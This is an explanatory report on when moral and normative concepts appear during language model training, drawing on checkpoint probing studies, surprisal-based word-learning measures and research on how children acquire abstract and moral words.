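# When moral and normative concepts form during language model training

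## The question and how concepts are dated in training

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Its settings start as random numbers, and it learns particular words and ideas gradually, over days or weeks of computation. Some developers publish copies of a model saved during training, which researchers can use to study when a given concept first appears and how firmly it holds afterwards.

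Normative concepts, such as wrong, fair and betrayal, are about what people ought or ought not to do, or what is good or bad to do. Physical concepts, such as heavy, above and melt, are about objects and their material properties, location or motion. Do normative concepts form later in training than physical ones, or are they less stable once formed? If so, should developers change when they apply alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its makers and users intend? Developers have usually done most of it at the end. If a model has no usable concept of betrayal early in training, showing it examples of loyal conduct then may do little good. But if the concept forms almost at the start, the model learns most of what it knows about betrayal before anyone tries to correct it.

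Much of what is known about moral content at successive checkpoints comes from one author's 2026 papers on small open models. No study yet appears to have compared moral and physical concepts under matched conditions.

### Stages of training and saved copies

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Each adjustment, made on a large batch of passages at once, is called a step. Post-training covers the later stages that turn the pretrained model into an assistant: instruction tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which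 rewards answers that pass some check.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such sequence in full. The models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code and other selected material in "midtraining", then 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents, before post-training began. For the model with 32 billion parameters, everything before post-training took about 47 days and post-training took about 9. A developer who followed this schedule and left alignment work until post-training would start it after about five sixths of the training time had passed. The stages overlap somewhat, since the developers deliberately included some instruction data in midtraining.

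A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at a given training step. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers already save checkpoints to recover from crashes. They publish them much less often, and *LLM360* reports that developers were disclosing less about the training of newer and more capable models. Studies of when concepts form therefore rely on a few open model families.

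Pythia is the oldest suite of model checkpoints in regular use. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order. They saved 154 checkpoints of each: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps. By comparing checkpoints, they found, for example, that in the larger models, accuracy on a task did not depend on how often the relevant terms occurred in the training text until after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training. The suite now also includes a 14-million-parameter model and nine extra training runs from different random starting points, which *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) recommends using to check whether a result is robust.

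Amber, the English-language model of the LLM360 project, has about 7 billion parameters and 360 checkpoints spread over 1.26 trillion tokens, about one every 3.5 billion tokens. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used all 360 in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, an early study of how properties such as truthfulness and toxicity become detectable during pretraining.

OLMo-2 1B, the smallest second-generation model in the OLMo family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), matters most for studying moral concepts. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 published checkpoints for it, but few come from early training, when the changes of interest occur. Ai2 later retrained the model from its starting point for a short stretch, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Ai2's description of these checkpoints, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, warns that the rerun is not identical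 to the original because training on such hardware is not fully repeatable. Dates taken from the rerun therefore may not match the released model exactly.

For OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and the Apertus models, the developers also released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, and *Represented but misread* (2026) uses these to follow a model beyond pretraining. The newest family is Olmicro, which Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 30, 2026) presented as a successor to Pythia's approach. It has five sizes, up to 2.7 billion parameters, and 1,707 checkpoints in total. All of these models are small by current standards. Ai2 notes that the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, so any findings about "fair" or "wrong" from Pythia checkpoints come from models with weak comprehension.

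### How a probe gives a date

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses 240 pairs of sentences to find out when during training OLMo-2 1B begins to distinguish moral offenses from other acts. The sentences in each pair differ in one word, and only one describes a moral offense, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman".

The model passes each sentence through 16 layers of computation. At every layer it computes, for every token, a list of 2,048 numbers, the hidden state. Reblitz-Richardson averages these lists over the tokens of the sentence, which leaves one list, *h*, per sentence and layer. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that works on *h* alone. It multiplies each of the 2,048 numbers by a weight of its own, adds up the products and adds a constant:

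*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

The probe labels a sentence morally loaded if *s* is above zero and neutral if it is below. Researchers fit the probe by adjusting *w* and *b* on labeled sentences until it labels most of them correctly, without changing the language model. The weights *w* define a direction in the space of hidden states along which sentences shift from neutral to morally loaded.

Separating one pair would prove nothing, because any two different sentences produce different hidden states, and some choice of weights can always tell them apart. Researchers therefore test the probe on pairs they did not use to fit its weights. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. If the probe does much better, the hidden states contain something that the loaded sentences have in common.

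Repeating the procedure at each checkpoint produces a curve of accuracy against training step. Reblitz-Richardson averages the accuracy over all 16 layers and defines the onset as the first checkpoint at which this mean reaches 0.70. For the "betrayed"/"greeted" set, the curve starts near 0.59 in the untrained model and has passed 0.70 by step 1,000. Step 1,000 is the first checkpoint after the start, so the crossing could have happened anywhere in between. Dating it more exactly would require a model family with very early checkpoints, such as Pythia.

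The date also depends on the threshold, and a threshold of 0.90 would give a later date from the same curve. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which dates the appearance of word categories such as animals, uses a different rule. Accuracy must reach 0.55 and be at least 0.05 above its value in the untrained model, and it must meet both conditions for three checkpoints in a row. On a curve that begins at 0.59, this threshold would be 0.64. Requiring three checkpoints is sensible because scores do not always climb steadily. When Liu and colleagues ran standard tests on every Amber checkpoint, the MMLU score fell before it rose, and the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, seemed to decline as training went on. An onset marks only the first time the curve crosses the threshold. Accuracy also does not measure how robust a distinction is, so Reblitz-Richardson measures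 critical noise, the amount of random disturbance in the hidden states at which the probe breaks down.

### Steps, tokens and shares of a run

Studies date concepts by training step, but the amount of text in a step varies between models. A Pythia step covers 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens each, or 2,097,152 tokens. An Amber step covers 2,240 passages of up to 2,048 tokens each, or about 4.6 million tokens, so step 1,000 of Amber comes after more than twice as much text as step 1,000 of Pythia.

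Steps can be converted to tokens for OLMo-2 1B because its checkpoint names include both. Ai2 labels step 10,000 with 21 billion tokens, step 20,000 with 42 billion and step 30,000 with 63 billion, which is 2.1 million tokens per step. Reblitz-Richardson examined training up to step 36,000, or about 76 billion tokens. Step 1,000 corresponds to about 2 billion.

Sources differ on how many tokens the model was trained on. Reblitz-Richardson gives about 2.2 trillion for the finished model. Ai2's model description, *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, gives 4 trillion for the main stage of pretraining and 50 billion more for mid-training. Ai2's code repository, *OLMo*, lists the last main-stage checkpoint as step 1,907,359, at 4,001 billion tokens. The shares of training in this report use Ai2's figures, which agree with each other and with the number of tokens per step.

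| Step | Tokens | Share of OLMo-2 1B's main stage | Share of a Pythia run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 0.5% | 7% |
| 36,000 | 76 billion | 1.9% | 25% |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 7.5% | 100% |
| 1,907,359 | 4 trillion | 100% | – |

OLMo-2 1B and Pythia use steps of the same size, but the same step falls at very different points in the two runs. The first one percent of training is 40 billion tokens for OLMo-2 1B and 3 billion for Pythia. Tokens are a safer unit for comparing models, but still an imperfect one, because the training data differs. Pythia learned from the Pile, a curated collection of English text, and OLMo mostly from web pages, so 2 billion tokens of each may not contain the word "betrayed" equally often. Checkpoint spacing also limits which questions a model family can be used to answer. Amber's checkpoints are about 3.5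 billion tokens apart, so a change completed within the first 2 billion tokens would be over before the first checkpoint.

### What it means for a model to have a concept

The probe on "betrayed" and "greeted" can succeed just because words like "betrayed", "stole" and "humiliated" appear in similar contexts, and a model that has learned this will give them similar hidden states. At this level, having the concept means distinguishing loaded words from neutral ones. A classifier that uses only a list of the words in each sentence, without a language model, can do much of the same job. Its accuracy is the lexical floor of a test set, and a probe has to beat that floor before its success is much evidence of anything beyond vocabulary.

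A more demanding test removes the morally loaded word. In another of Reblitz-Richardson's sets, a woman lies to her parents "to protect" her younger brother or "to humiliate" him, and a man gives his last loaf to a "hungry" stranger or to a "wealthy" one. The act is the same within each pair. "Hungry" and "wealthy" are not moral terms, and the difference in moral value comes from how the word fits with the rest of the sentence. Hidden states that reflect this difference encode moral value compositionally. Reblitz-Richardson states explicitly that even this set does not test moral reasoning.

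Neither result shows that the concept governs what the model writes. A matrix called the readout turns the last hidden state into a score for each possible next token, and it also has to be learned during training. He et al. call information "available" when a probe can find it in the hidden states and "natively expressed" when the model's own scores favor the right answer. In their example, the model should score "are" above "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", but early in training a probe can detect the plural subject before the output reflects it. Even native expression of a moral concept doesn't show that the concept governs the model's behavior, because a finished model may score "wrong" above "right" as the next word after a description of a betrayal and still help a user plan one.

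Alignment training aims to shape a model's behavior, so when to apply it depends most directly on when a concept begins to control the model's output. The measurements across checkpoints mostly concern vocabulary and context. Finding that "betrayed" is separable as a word early in training doesn't show when, or whether, the same distinction begins to affect what the model does.

### Abstract, valenced and normative words

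Moral words also differ from physical ones in ways unrelated to morality. Psychologists ask people to rate words for concreteness, which is how far the meaning can be experienced through the senses, and for valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the meaning is. "Justice" is abstract, pleasant and normative, while "number" is only abstract. "Disgusting" has a strong valence, but it applies to spoiled milk as readily as to conduct. "Betrayed" and "greeted" both name something one person does to another and are about equally abstract, but "betrayed" is clearly more unpleasant, so a probe could separate them by valence alone.

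Research on people supports keeping these properties apart. *Abstract conceptual feature ratings* treats morality and quantity as separate dimensions of abstract words, with "courage" as an example of the moral kind. *A Future of Words* cites an analysis of brain-imaging studies in which number, emotion, moral judgment and thinking about other minds engaged overlapping but partly different brain areas. Still, the kinds are not sharply separated. *Quantifying the Multidimensionality of Abstract Concepts*, a set of Italian word ratings, notes that some researchers had classed "honour" as a social concept and others as an emotional one, and finds that many words combine moral, social and mental-state content.

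People typically learn abstract words later than concrete ones, and more through explanation than by having the thing pointed out to them, according to *Consensus Paper*, a joint review of the field. If a language model learned "justice" later than "stone", the abstractness of "justice" might be the whole reason. Comparing "justice" with "number" removes most of the difference in abstractness, and comparing "betrayed" with "disgusting" does the same for unpleasantness. The words in each pair also need to be about equally common in the training text.

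## How children learn abstract and moral words

Children learn abstract words later than concrete ones on average, but among abstract words they seem to learn the emotional ones first. Moral words are abstract and have strong valence, so a language model that followed the same pattern would learn "heavy" before "cruel", and "cruel" before an equally common but neutral abstract word such as "average". Whether to expect this of a model depends on why children show the pattern, which psychologists disagree about.

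### How researchers date a child's words

Researchers usually measure the vocabulary of children under three by giving parents a list of words and asking which ones the child knows. Wordbank, a public database, holds more than 42,000 completed checklists. Reggin, Muraki and Pexman (2021), in *Development of Abstract Word Knowledge*, searched Wordbank's nearly 600 words for abstract ones, meaning words that adults rate below 3 on a concreteness scale from 1 to 5. They found 96, none of them a noun. These include "the", "and", "with", "yes" and "no", and some words with more content, such as "yucky", "careful", "better" and "think".

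The checklists stop at about the age when abstract vocabulary starts to grow. For later ages, researchers have often relied on adults' estimates of when they learned each word. *Acquisition of abstract concepts is influenced by emotional valence*, by Ponari, Norbury and Vigliocco, combines such estimates for 13,266 English words with ratings of concreteness and valence. By these estimates, abstract words make up less than 10% of children's vocabulary before the age of four and more than 40% by twelve. Their share rises fastest at about eight and a half.

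Few people can remember learning a particular word, so adults' estimates of when they learned it may partly reflect how rare or difficult it seems. Ponari and colleagues compared the estimates with subtitles from a BBC television channel for children aged 6 to 12, and found that words adults rated as learned early occurred more often there. They acknowledge that this is evidence of when children encounter a word, which may be before they understand it.

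Vocabulary tests give more direct evidence. Reggin and colleagues used multiple-choice tests that students took between second grade and university. They set a word's age of acquisition at the lowest grade in which an estimated 50 to 70% of students knew it, much like the threshold used to date the onset of a concept in a model. Across 9,916 words, students learned abstract words later than concrete ones, even after the analysis controlled for word frequency. Frequency explained about 11% of the variation in age of acquisition beyond the other factors, and concreteness about 9%. All the factors together explained 43%, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

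### The head start of emotional words

The adult estimates also show that the effect of valence depends on whether a word is abstract or concrete. Among the 5,461 abstract words that Ponari and colleagues analyzed, adults estimated that both positive and negative words were learned earlier than neutral ones, though the gap was much clearer for positive words. Among concrete words, they placed positive words first, then neutral ones, then negative ones.

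Reggin and colleagues found the same kind of interaction in the test results. Neutral abstract words came later than neutral concrete words, and emotional charge reduced the delay. But the effect was tiny, since adding every interaction between concreteness and the other properties, including valence, explained less than one additional percent of the variation. If the same held for a language model, the unpleasantness of "betrayed" would affect when the model learned the word far less than its frequency in the training text would.

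Ponari and colleagues used a lexical decision task to test whether children handle emotional words better. Children aged 6 to 11 helped a cartoon alien learn English by listening to 48 real words and 48 invented ones and pressing a button to show which were real. With the abstract and concrete words matched for length, frequency and estimated age of acquisition, the children recognized both kinds about equally well. Valence made a difference only for positive abstract words, and only at ages eight and nine.

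The researchers suggest that the six- and seven-year-olds knew too few of the words for an effect to show, and that the ten- and eleven-year-olds had caught up on the neutral ones. That is plausible, but the analysis included only 16 children aged eight or nine. The task is also undemanding, since a child can recognize "mercy" as a real word without knowing what it means.

Later experiments have also found partial and inconsistent effects. In a study reviewed by Reggin and colleagues, Lund and colleagues (2019) measured how fast five- to seven-year-olds responded in a lexical decision task. Valence interacted with concreteness only in the six-year-olds, who responded faster to positive abstract words than to neutral ones. In *Effects of Emotional Valence and Concreteness on Children's Recognition Memory*, Kim, Sidhu and Pexman (2020) had 87 children aged seven and eight listen to a list of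 words and, ten minutes later, pick them out from a longer list. The children recognized more of the negative abstract words (67%) than of the neutral (61%) or positive ones (62%), while valence had no effect on concrete words. The interaction between valence and concreteness disappeared when the researchers used a score that also counts false recognitions.

In *The role of emotional valence in learning novel abstract concepts*, Ponari, Norbury and Vigliocco (2020) taught children words they did not yet know, which comes closer to observing acquisition. Seven- to nine-year-olds later defined emotional words, such as "tyranny", better than neutral ones, such as "trend". Nine- and ten-year-olds showed no such difference, and emotional words had no advantage in a lexical decision task.

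Emotion is linked to earlier learning of concrete words as well as abstract ones. In *The acquisition of emotion-laden words from childhood to adolescence* (2022), 360 people from preschool age to adolescence named drawings of objects such as a cake, a tomb and a rainbow. Children learned the positive nouns earlier, and differences in familiarity and frequency did not explain this.

Winter (2023), in *Abstract concepts and emotion*, makes the most thorough case against giving emotion a special role in abstract meaning. The original hypothesis covered both positive and negative words, so Winter argues that experiments that find an effect for only one kind could equally count against it. Winter also collected ratings for ten languages other than English. Strongly positive or negative words tended to be more abstract in eight of them, as in English, but not in Mandarin or Cantonese. Even where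 the tendency exists, it describes only a small subset of abstract words, and it reverses when abstractness is measured by something other than concreteness ratings. The ratings don't directly measure when children learn words, but they weaken the idea that emotion is the general route into abstract vocabulary.

What adults say to children could explain part of the positive advantage. Ponari and colleagues looked at 766 words from recorded speech to children that had ratings for both valence and concreteness. Of these, 363 were positive and 63 were negative. More than half of the 50 most frequent words were positive, and none were negative. Children may therefore learn "kind" before "cruel" simply because they hear it more. Reggin and colleagues controlled for word frequency in general subtitles, but this may not remove a bias specific to how adults talk to children. Many of the moral words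 that researchers use to test language models, such as "betrayed" and "humiliated", are negative, and the evidence for an early advantage is weaker for negative words.

### Emotion, language and other people

One explanation of how children learn abstract words, the affective embodiment account, is that they connect these words with feelings, as they connect concrete words with what they see and touch. For example, a child who hears "love" while being cuddled connects the word with the feeling. According to Ponari and colleagues, this could also teach children that some words refer to states inside a person and not to things in the world. Children can then start to sort other abstract words.

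The main evidence for this account is that children learn emotional abstract words early. Reggin and colleagues add evidence from ratings of how strongly people feel a word's meaning as a sensation inside the body. Children learned abstract words later than concrete words when both had weak bodily sensations, but not significantly later when both had strong ones. The first abstract words children learn fit the account less well. Of the 42 early checklist words that have valence ratings, 18 are neutral, so children under three must have some other way of learning abstract words.

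The main alternative is that children learn abstract words from language. Gleitman and colleagues set out an influential version in "Hard Words" (2005), which Ponari and colleagues summarize. In this account, children first learn concrete words by matching them to what they see. These words help them work out the grammar of simple sentences, which then narrows down the meaning of harder words. For example, "think" and "worry" can both come before "about" and a topic, which is a clue that both describe something mental. This process, called syntactic bootstrapping, implies that children cannot learn many abstract words until their grammar is fairly advanced. Other researchers give grammar no special role and suppose that children learn abstract words from the words that tend to occur with them.

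A more moderate position is that every word draws on perception, action and emotion, but that language matters more for some words than for others. Granito, Scorolli and Borghi (2015) write in *Naming a Lego World* that verbal information may help a child acquire a concrete word but is crucial for acquiring an abstract one.

The experiment by Lund and colleagues supports a role for language. Children with better language skills responded faster to neutral abstract words, where emotion cannot help. Reggin and colleagues tested the prediction that meeting a word in varied contexts helps most when the word is abstract. Students learned words earlier if the words appeared in more varied contexts, but the benefit was the same for abstract and concrete words. Experience with language therefore seems to help with vocabulary in general. Their study did not test the role of grammar, so it does not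 rule out syntactic bootstrapping.

Other researchers emphasize the people a child learns from. *Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts* notes that the thing a mother is talking about is more often absent when she uses an abstract word than when she uses a concrete one. An infant then has to rely on social understanding to work out what she means, which might explain why abstract words take longer to learn. A caregiver can also explain a word, apply it to something the child has just done, or correct a misunderstanding. Some indirect evidence comes from a study described by Reggin and colleagues, in which eight- and nine-year-olds who had used a pacifier a great deal in early childhood were especially slow to respond to abstract words. The researchers who ran the study think the pacifier got in the way of early conversation. This is weak support, because families that rely on pacifiers may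 differ in other ways too.

These accounts are compatible, and most researchers accept some mixture of them. *A Future of Words* argues that the mixture varies with the kind of concept, with numbers, emotions and mental states depending to different degrees on language, social contact and inner experience. Children may use all three to learn moral words. For example, a child hears "that's not fair" from other people, in a recognizable kind of sentence, and usually when someone is upset.

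### Moral words in children's speech

*Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* (Ramezani, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of children's moral vocabulary. It covers about 385,000 utterances by English-speaking children aged one to six and 626,000 by their caretakers. It uses Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into five areas, each with a good and a bad side: care and harm, fairness and cheating, authority and subversion, loyalty and betrayal, and purity and degradation.

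The researchers started from a dictionary of about 2,000 moral words. Many of these words also have non-moral meanings, so they grouped utterances by similarity to separate "is that fair enough" from "did you like the fair". They then asked people to label 1,371 utterances and used those labels to classify the rest automatically.

At age one, words about care and harm, such as "help", "hug" and "hurt", made up more than 95% of children's moral language. The share of words about fairness and cheating rose gradually to more than 10% by age six, and the share about authority reached 5% by age five. Words about loyalty and betrayal never exceeded 2%. Almost all the positive words about purity were religious, such as "church" and "praying", and most of the negative utterances about purity described ordinary dirt.

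Care leads early partly because it is defined broadly. "Help Carrie wash dish" counts as moral language, though a toddler who asks for help need not have any idea that people ought to help one another. The percentages also measure how often children talk about something, not whether they know the words. Ramezani and colleagues found no significant difference in estimated age of acquisition between fairness words and loyalty words, even though children talk about fairness much more. A four-year-old has far more occasions to complain about unequal shares than to accuse anyone of betrayal.

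Children used "fair" more often to protest, in phrases like "It's not fair", than in a positive sense. They also talked about cheating more than their caretakers did, and about fairness less.

Children used "should" and "must" gradually more often as they got older, in both moral and non-moral sentences, though caretakers used them much more at every stage. In moral contexts, both groups used these verbs most often to talk about care and harm. The next most common topics tended to be fairness and loyalty for children, and authority, fairness and purity for caretakers.

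The evidence is thinner for "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong", the most general moral words. Ramezani and colleagues plot their results by moral area, without separate ages for these four words. These words would also be harder to date than "unfair" or "cheating", because they have so many nonmoral uses, as in "a good dinner" or "the wrong shoe".

*Acquiring religious words* (Viertel, Reis and Rohlfing, 2023) is a small German study of "mercy" (*Barmherzigkeit*), a rare moral word that Germans now know almost exclusively from religious texts and services. Eight children aged seven and eight read the Bible story of Jonah with a parent, who had been told to discuss the concept. The children then saw picture stories in which someone was guilty of something, and chose which of four endings showed a merciful response. The other endings showed someone being just, kind or hard-hearted. The children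 clearly chose the merciful ending in 57% of cases when the story was religious, but never when it took place at home or at school, although forgiveness had the same structure in both settings.

The study included only eight children, so its results are only suggestive, and the children had just finished reading a Bible story, which may have made the religious pictures easier. It still illustrates how a learner can seem to have a moral concept while using it only in the setting where the word usually appears. The study offers little evidence that richer conversation produces better understanding. Children whose parents spoke more emotionally about mercy also spoke more emotionally about it themselves, but neither emotional language nor discussion of different characters' perspectives predicted how well a child did on the picture test.

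### Knowing a word and making a moral judgment

Moral vocabulary and moral behavior can develop at different times. In the research that Ramezani and colleagues review, children keep their group's secrets, a simple form of loyalty, from about age four, but words about loyalty are still rare in their speech at six. By contrast, young children readily call things "dirty" before they show disgust at moral violations, which a study of four-, six- and eight-year-olds found only in the oldest group.

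Some psychologists think infants make moral evaluations long before they learn any moral words. In a 2011 experiment, 75% of nine-month-olds reached for a puppet that had helped another puppet open a box rather than one that had got in its way. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, failed twice to reproduce this result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated a related 2007 experiment with detailed advice from one of its original researchers, and 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper.

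*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports a preference for helpers in where infants looked, but not in what they reached for. It lists five earlier papers with failed replications and suggests that looking may be the more sensitive measure. At best, whether the preference appears depends on the method. Even a reliable preference for helpers would fall far short of a concept of wrongdoing, because an infant could like the helpful puppet without any idea that the other one should have behaved differently.

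Understanding a word also comes in degrees, so a single age of acquisition can be misleading. Reggin and colleagues describe a study of emotion words in which children understood "love" at about four but failed harder tasks, such as defining it, until about thirteen.

### What a learner with only text should do

During pretraining, a language model learns only from text. It has no body, cannot see the object someone is naming, and has no parent to correct it. The accounts of children's learning therefore lead to different expectations about the order in which a model should learn words.

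If children learn abstract words from language, a language model should be good at learning them too. Concrete words would be at a disadvantage, because the model can't see or touch what they describe. It would have to learn both "heavy" and "unfair" from the words around them, and the gap between concrete and abstract words should shrink or vanish once the words are equally common and appear in equally varied contexts. Chang and Bergen provide the most direct test, comparing children's word learning with that of language models.

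Syntactic bootstrapping adds the more specific prediction that a model will learn words such as "think", "must" and "should" only after it has learned the sentence patterns that reveal their meaning. It is less clear what the theory implies about how a model begins learning, because children begin by matching words to visible things, and a model has to learn grammar without that step.

According to the emotion account, children learn "cruel" early because they have felt hurt. If that is right, there is no reason to expect a language model to learn "cruel" before "average" when the two words are equally frequent. But text might supply a substitute for feeling. Pleasant words tend to appear near other pleasant words, so a model could learn a word's valence from its neighbors.

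In *Learning new words via reading*, Dong, Mak and colleagues (2024) gave 76 adults short stories containing invented adjectives, such as a "plarous" argument between friends. When the adults later guessed what the adjectives meant, their guesses matched the emotional tone of the stories. Children find it harder to infer a word's emotional tone. In *How do children learn new words via reading emotional narratives?*, Dong, Mak and colleagues found that 118 children aged 7 to 11 later recognized 75% of the invented words from negative stories and 73% from positive ones, against 67% from neutral ones. But when asked whether a word was positive, negative or neutral, the children were right only 37% of the time, barely better than the 33% expected from guessing.

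Both groups of readers already knew what an argument feels like, so neither experiment shows that text alone is enough. An emotional head start in a language model would mean that patterns in text can produce the effect without any feeling, which would weaken the case that feeling is necessary to explain the effect in children.

On the social account, a model lacks the explanations and corrections that help a child apply a word in new situations. It might learn moral words early but use them narrowly, as the German children did with "mercy". But text contains many arguments about what is fair and who betrayed whom, which may make up for some of the missing conversation. Testing a moral distinction in contexts unlike those where its word usually appears in training would show whether the model uses the word narrowly.

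Ramezani and colleagues trained simple word models, which represent each word by the words that occur near it, only on transcripts of conversations between young children and their caretakers. They then used these representations to train a classifier on the utterances that people had labeled for moral content. The classifier identified moral content in tweets, Reddit comments and descriptions of social norms better than chance, and it did better with representations from much larger text collections. So even conversations with young children contain enough information to help identify moral subject matter. However, the classifier depended on human labels, and it was trained to detect whether a sentence was about a moral topic, not whether anyone in it had acted wrongly.

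## When language models learn concrete and abstract words

Language models learn common words before rare ones, and whether a word is concrete or abstract seems to make little difference once researchers control for frequency. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), Chang and Bergen tested four small models on words from a vocabulary checklist for toddlers. A word's frequency in the training text explained more than 90% of the variation in when a model learned it, compared with about 1% in children. Concreteness helped predict when children learned a word but had no significant effect in the models.

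This fits the view that children learn concrete words early because they can see and touch what the words describe. If the reason were instead that concrete words appear in easier sentences, the models should have learned them early too.

### Dating a word by its surprisal

Parents can report when a child first says "walk", but a model needs a different measure. Chang and Bergen used surprisal, which shows how badly a model predicted a word that actually occurred:

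surprisal = −log₂ *P*(word, given its context)

If the model gives the word a probability of 1/2, the surprisal is 1 bit. Each further halving adds a bit, so a probability of 1/1,024 means a surprisal of 10 bits.

The researchers trained the four models, which had between 37 and 109 million parameters, from scratch on books and Wikipedia articles. GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older kind of network, predicted each token from the ones before it. BERT and a second LSTM filled in a missing token from the text on both sides.

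Of the 651 words on the checklist, 611 were single tokens for these models. For each of these 611, Chang and Bergen averaged a model's surprisal over up to 512 occurrences in text the models had not trained on. They repeated this at 208 points during training, more than half of them in the first tenth, which gave a learning curve for every word in every model. To smooth out noise, they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to each one. A word counted as learned at the step where its fitted curve crossed a cutoff halfway between the surprisal of random guessing and the lowest surprisal the model reached for that word.

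For example, the LSTM's lowest surprisal on the word "for" was 4.4 bits, a probability of about 1 in 21. Random guessing among about 30,000 tokens gives 14.9 bits. The cutoff is halfway between the two, (14.9 + 4.4) / 2 = 9.65 bits, so the LSTM counts as having learned "for" when it began to give the word a probability of about 1 in 800 in the places where it belonged.

That is about 37 times better than guessing, but it is far from a good prediction, let alone understanding. The cutoff is also easier to reach for words that the model never predicts well. If the lowest surprisal for a rare word were 10 bits, the word would reach the cutoff at a probability of about 1 in 5,600. Still, the main results do not seem to depend on the choice of cutoff. Chang and Bergen tried other cutoffs at intervals of 10%, and nearly all the significant effects kept the same direction.

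Researchers still use versions of this method. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026), for example, applies it to action words in models that also receive visual input.

### Why frequency matters so much

The first words the models learned included "the", "and", "she" and "with", and the last included "giraffe", "popsicle", "crayon" and "zebra". Children started with words such as "mommy", "ball" and "dog", and were late to learn "if", "would", "above" and "hate".

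After controlling for word frequency, Chang and Bergen found no significant effect of concreteness in either direction on when the models learned words. The models did learn abstract words earlier, but the concrete words on the checklist were also rarer in the training text (the correlation between concreteness and log frequency was −0.64). If a model learned "would" before "zebra", for example, the difference in frequency could explain the order.

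Word frequency alone accounted for 91 to 94% of the variation in when the models learned words, and all five properties in the analysis together accounted for 92 to 95%. In children, the same five explained 43%. The other properties included the word's length, the length of the sentences it occurs in, and its part of speech. GPT-2 and the one-directional LSTM learned verbs earlier than equally common nouns, whereas English-speaking children learn nouns first. Many words in tests of moral concepts, such as "betrayed" and "humiliated", are verbs, so a comparison with physical nouns such as "stone" would have to account for part of speech.

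The checklist contains few moral words. None of its abstract words are nouns, so "justice" and "betrayal" are missing, and Chang and Bergen did not analyze its moral words separately. They also left out valence, so their results don't show whether models learn emotional abstract words slightly earlier than other abstract words, as children seem to. At most, the results give us reason to expect, by default, that a model will learn "cruel" at about the same time as "heavy" if the two are equally common.

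Frequency also affects how stable a word is once a model has learned it. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) followed five training runs of English models. The models learned frequent tokens earlier, were less likely to forget them during training and predicted them better at the end. Predictions of frequent tokens also varied less between runs. A moral word could therefore look less stable than a physical one just because it is rarer.

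Frequency may matter less in children because they get better at learning words as they grow. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a handful of times. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used checklists for 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese to estimate an exponent for this change. The exponent is 1 if each example of a word counts as much later in childhood as earlier, and higher if later examples count for more. It was between 10.6 and 13.3 for the children, and about 1 for GPT-2 models that Frank trained on 24 million words of speech to children.

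If a model needs about as many examples to learn a late word as an early one, it will learn the most frequent words first. That would help explain why frequency has the largest effect on when models learn a word. Frank suggests that children's word learning may speed up partly because they use the language they already know to work out new words, which is close to syntactic bootstrapping. The models showed no similar speed-up, though they were small and had little training text.

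The order in which models learn words is also of little use for predicting the order in which children learn them. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), adding the models' order to frequency, concreteness and word class did not improve predictions of when children learn words. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) similarly found that, for 225 Spanish nouns, surprisal did not reliably improve predictions based on frequency and word length. Evidence from children therefore can't replace measurements of the models.

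### Other signs that a model has learned a word

Low surprisal where a word occurs is only part of knowing it. A model that gave "cruel" a high probability everywhere would do well on this test, but it would also predict "cruel" after "She put the soup in the". Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, therefore also measured predictions where a word does not occur. Other measures, for a total of nine, compared the predictions with those of a much larger model or weighted contexts by their probability under the small model itself. They applied these measures to GPT-2 models they had trained on three text collections, the smallest with 29 million tokens of speech to children and the largest with about 600 million words from varied sources. They dated each word by when its curve leveled off, instead of using a halfway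 cutoff.

Most pairs of measures agreed only weakly or not at all, and no measure gave an order of word learning that correlated with children's above 0.31. Predictions in places where a word does not belong settled late, and at about the same time for all eight sample words. Frequency explained only 6% of the variation on this measure. A model may therefore learn where "cruel" belongs well before it finishes learning to rule the word out elsewhere.

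Ficarra and colleagues also report that their models did better with abstract words than with concrete ones, whereas children do better with concrete words. Judging by their own figures, the reason seems to be word frequency. On the measure closest to Chang and Bergen's, in the models with the most training text, concreteness alone explained about 30% of the variation in when words were learned. Frequency alone explained 61.4%, and adding concreteness and the other three properties raised this only to 61.6%.

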